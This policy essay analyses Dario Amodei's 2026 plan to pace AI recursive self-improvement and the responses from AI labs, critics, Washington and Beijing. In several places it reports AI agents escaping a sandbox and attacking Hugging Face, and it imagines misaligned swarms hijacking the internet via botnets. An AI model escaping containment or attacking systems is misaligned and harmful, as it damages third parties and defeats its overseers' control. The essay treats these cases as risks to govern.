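*Should we pace AI self improvement* (Fist and Khan) describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees, from every American frontier company, asked the government to help develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Dario Amodei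 published a plan for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for reconsidering. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He thought that in 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

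He also explained why he hadn't wanted to slow down in 2023. He thought laboratories could not have used the time well, because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

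Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei never explains how he got from that test to a captured internet within a year. The second objection is fair, since his date is only a guess. The first is weaker, because the agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI had put them so that they could do no harm with the safeguards off.

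### Three steps and a limit

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because a company can lawfully slow down alone but may break competition law by agreeing with its competitors to do so. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that a court could treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, and that existing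 exemptions give only partial protection.

The third step is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes Amodei's four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. At the third level, the two countries would agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for this is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles.

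Amodei also sets a limit on how far the democracies should slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that American companies may slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with China's Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If nothing went wrong, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

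Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape control and then assuming it will obey Beijing. But the passage covers both possibilities. The phrase "carefully preventing" is harder to defend, since the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he admits Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones.

The limit also leaves less time than the extra year or two Amodei wants. In his November essay, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Slowing down until that lead was gone would usually gain at most six to 12 months. Any further time would have to come from slowing China, either through an agreement or through the export controls and action against distillation that Amodei also recommends.

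### The replies from other laboratories

Within two days the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had endorsed the essay. Musk posted "Dario is right." *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. In *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the dangers Altman names are that people will lose control of AI and that one person or company will gain too much power through it.

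The New Indian Express points out that none of the three men named a rate in these endorsements. It also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had called Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Altman's promise about evaluators was more concrete than these endorsements, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI kept it.

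OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing their best models that autumn, saying they had promised to moderate the pace rather than stop. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Trump and Beijing say no

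Trump replied on Monday 14 September. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

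Both men asserted an extreme version of premise 2, in which the winner takes everything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is hardest to sustain under that condition. The New Indian Express applies the model to Amodei's plan and finds that the plan fits Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races. To escape Subversion, the follower must fear catastrophe more, yet the September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

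Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what China can do. The title refers to the imaginary Soviet lead in missiles that Kennedy campaigned on. The comparison fits anyone who thinks China is ahead, but Trump and Bessent both said America was ahead. They worried about losing that lead, and an American slowdown could make this happen even if the worry is mistaken now.

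China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also responded on the Monday, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. In a harsher editorial, the state-run Global Times conceded that the essay might look like a plan for global security, but called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The same weekend, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

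The charge of containment largely fits Amodei's policy on chips. He wants to keep restricting what China can buy, and says openly that the purpose is to preserve an American lead. But pacing would slow his own company first, so his chip policy doesn't show that pacing is containment in disguise. To Beijing, though, the offer looks like accepting second place in return for a safer world. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never agree to a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and that America should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

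The way Amodei writes about China may also make it harder to win domestic support for a deal. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), by a freelance policy adviser in The Straits Times, cites a study in which people became less willing to cooperate with an adversary against a common threat after hearing that adversary described in negative terms. The study was about the public, and the adviser admits that leaders might react differently.

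### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *Il Foglio* goes further and calls the plan a cartel, arguing that Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on competitors who would find it harder to bear. Andreessen had divided advocates of AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "bootleggers", and *Il Foglio* describes Amodei as both.

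Whether the plan would help Anthropic depends on which rule it sets. If every company needed an expensive certificate before it could train a model of a certain ability, the companies already past that point would gain, since newcomers would have to pay before they had any customers. A limit on how fast the best models can improve would instead restrict the leaders most and give the companies behind them time to catch up.

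The evaluators' independence is a more serious problem. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for the government, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic will pay a second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to the industry. But a company that can dismiss its evaluators has some power over them even if they are honest. Amodei would let governments supply or license the evaluators, which would solve much of this problem.

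David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that the risk of being sued already gave them a reason to be careful. He is right that each company can slow down without permission if it acts alone. The risk of lawsuits is a reason to avoid moderate harms, such as the July attack by the agents on a company that wasn't OpenAI's customer, because a court can make OpenAI pay for them. But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that ruined the company or killed the people who would have sued it.

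Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, had objected that an essay Amodei published in June would not restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, as opposed to its release. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection because they cover training and use inside companies, but they would apply only in the United States unless China agrees to something similar.

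### The law Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for an American law on frontier AI. The fullest accounts are Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
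| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A company waits 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait |
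| Pacing | An agency sets the safety and security that each level of capability requires, and blocks models that fall short |

States could still pass stricter rules in many areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. This is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI asked for in 2025.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow the cycle and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Work on safety would probably be exempt. For the fifth principle, he would rather block unsafe models than cap computing power.

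Hot Air objects that Chinese laboratories wouldn't be bound. It cites an index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. It also cites a paper in which 33 researchers, including some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, set out a five-stage route to AI that improves itself. One index is weak evidence that China has nearly caught up, but the objection holds even if the American lead is as long as Amodei thinks.

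The speed limit's effect on America's lead can be estimated roughly. If both countries produce a new generation of models every six months, and each wait delays the next American generation by its full length, a Chinese laboratory that started six months behind and never slowed down would catch up after about 18 months with a 90-day wait, or about two years with a 60-day wait. Starting a year behind, it would need twice as long. The real loss should be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, and because a laboratory that learns by distilling American models has less to copy when they arrive more slowly. But a long wait in America alone would eventually break Amodei's rule about keeping the lead.

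An agreement with China would solve that problem if each side could check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express argues that SALT is the wrong model, because satellites could count missiles but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a successor model or answering users' questions. It points instead to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where the signatories couldn't detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside a company could tell what it was using a model for, but a treaty that relied on them would require Chinese and American laboratories to admit inspectors trusted by the other country's government.

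Domestic politics were slightly more favourable. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take over in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders had joined calls for a bill. But Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

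### What the two governments agreed

The two governments discussed AI at Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, within two weeks of calling pacing a conspiracy and a Cold War playbook. Axios reported that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) quoted the Chinese statement, which called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names differ only because the Trump administration usually calls AI "super intelligence". Amodei applauded the incident channel in a footnote to his November essay.

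On 29 September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had therefore accepted some of the measures for pacing AI development within three weeks of rejecting the idea, though the accord was not legally binding.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

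Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's account because it also covers civilian AI, but it describes a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions.

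| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The official summary made the same point |
| Trump and Xi, United States, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not act autonomously in major operations | Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control |

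The Lima agreement was narrower but better documented than Trump and Xi's promise about military AI, which rested mainly on what Bessent said in a television interview. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House's written statement and says the Chinese summary echoed it. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

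Even as Bessent describes it, the promise is vague. Bessent didn't say which operations count as major, and an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI is "involved" in the decision. The promise wouldn't require either country to give up a weapon or delay a model.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. He repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", but added that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This position was softer than September's but still far from an offer to slow down.

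Bessent treated safety and competition as separate subjects. "We must stay ahead," he said of the race, and he thought having American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### Whether China will talk

By November, China had negotiated about AI with two American presidents, starting with formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Xi had raised human control of AI himself. This contradicts opponents of a slowdown, who often assume that China won't negotiate. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, according to Hot Air, so officials in both countries have now described the danger that Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent.

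But governments can hold talks without giving up much. Premise 3, that the rival won't stop, depends on whether China would accept a limit on its own AI, and by the end of November neither government had publicly offered the other such a limit. China had refused to be contained, which is different from refusing to slow down alongside America. The American president had rejected a slowdown outright, so the two governments' statements gave more support to the claim that America would never stop than to the same claim about China.

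A serious test of premise 3 would be an offer that left China no worse off than before, such as a waiting period of equal length in both countries, with inspectors in both. If China refused, the premise would be much stronger. The offer would have to include something on chips, since a country with far less computing power has little reason to accept rules that keep it behind. It would also have to take account of other countries. The New Indian Express points out that every measure for slowing China would also slow India, which has had no say.

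### Whether anyone spent a lead on caution

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei all justify an American lead partly by the time it would give for safety. By the end of November 2026 companies had used a little of that time. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment weren't good enough by then. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and let six METR researchers in from mid-October. It tried out its own speed limit by keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

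Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China, and it goes further than Anthropic's scaling policy requires. With the much shorter 14-day wait, a Chinese laboratory six months behind would need about seven years to catch up, on the assumptions used above for the 90-day wait.

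OpenAI slowed down after an accident, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence that a company is willing to give up a lead. The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced it, though they had been volatile since their debut and may have risen for other reasons.

The American government did not give up any of its lead over China to make time for safety. Bessent wanted the laboratories to stay at the frontier, and Trump objected that regulation might cost trillions of dollars. The time for safety came from companies that risked falling behind one another. Google, which had endorsed pacing in September, was still releasing new models in mid-November.
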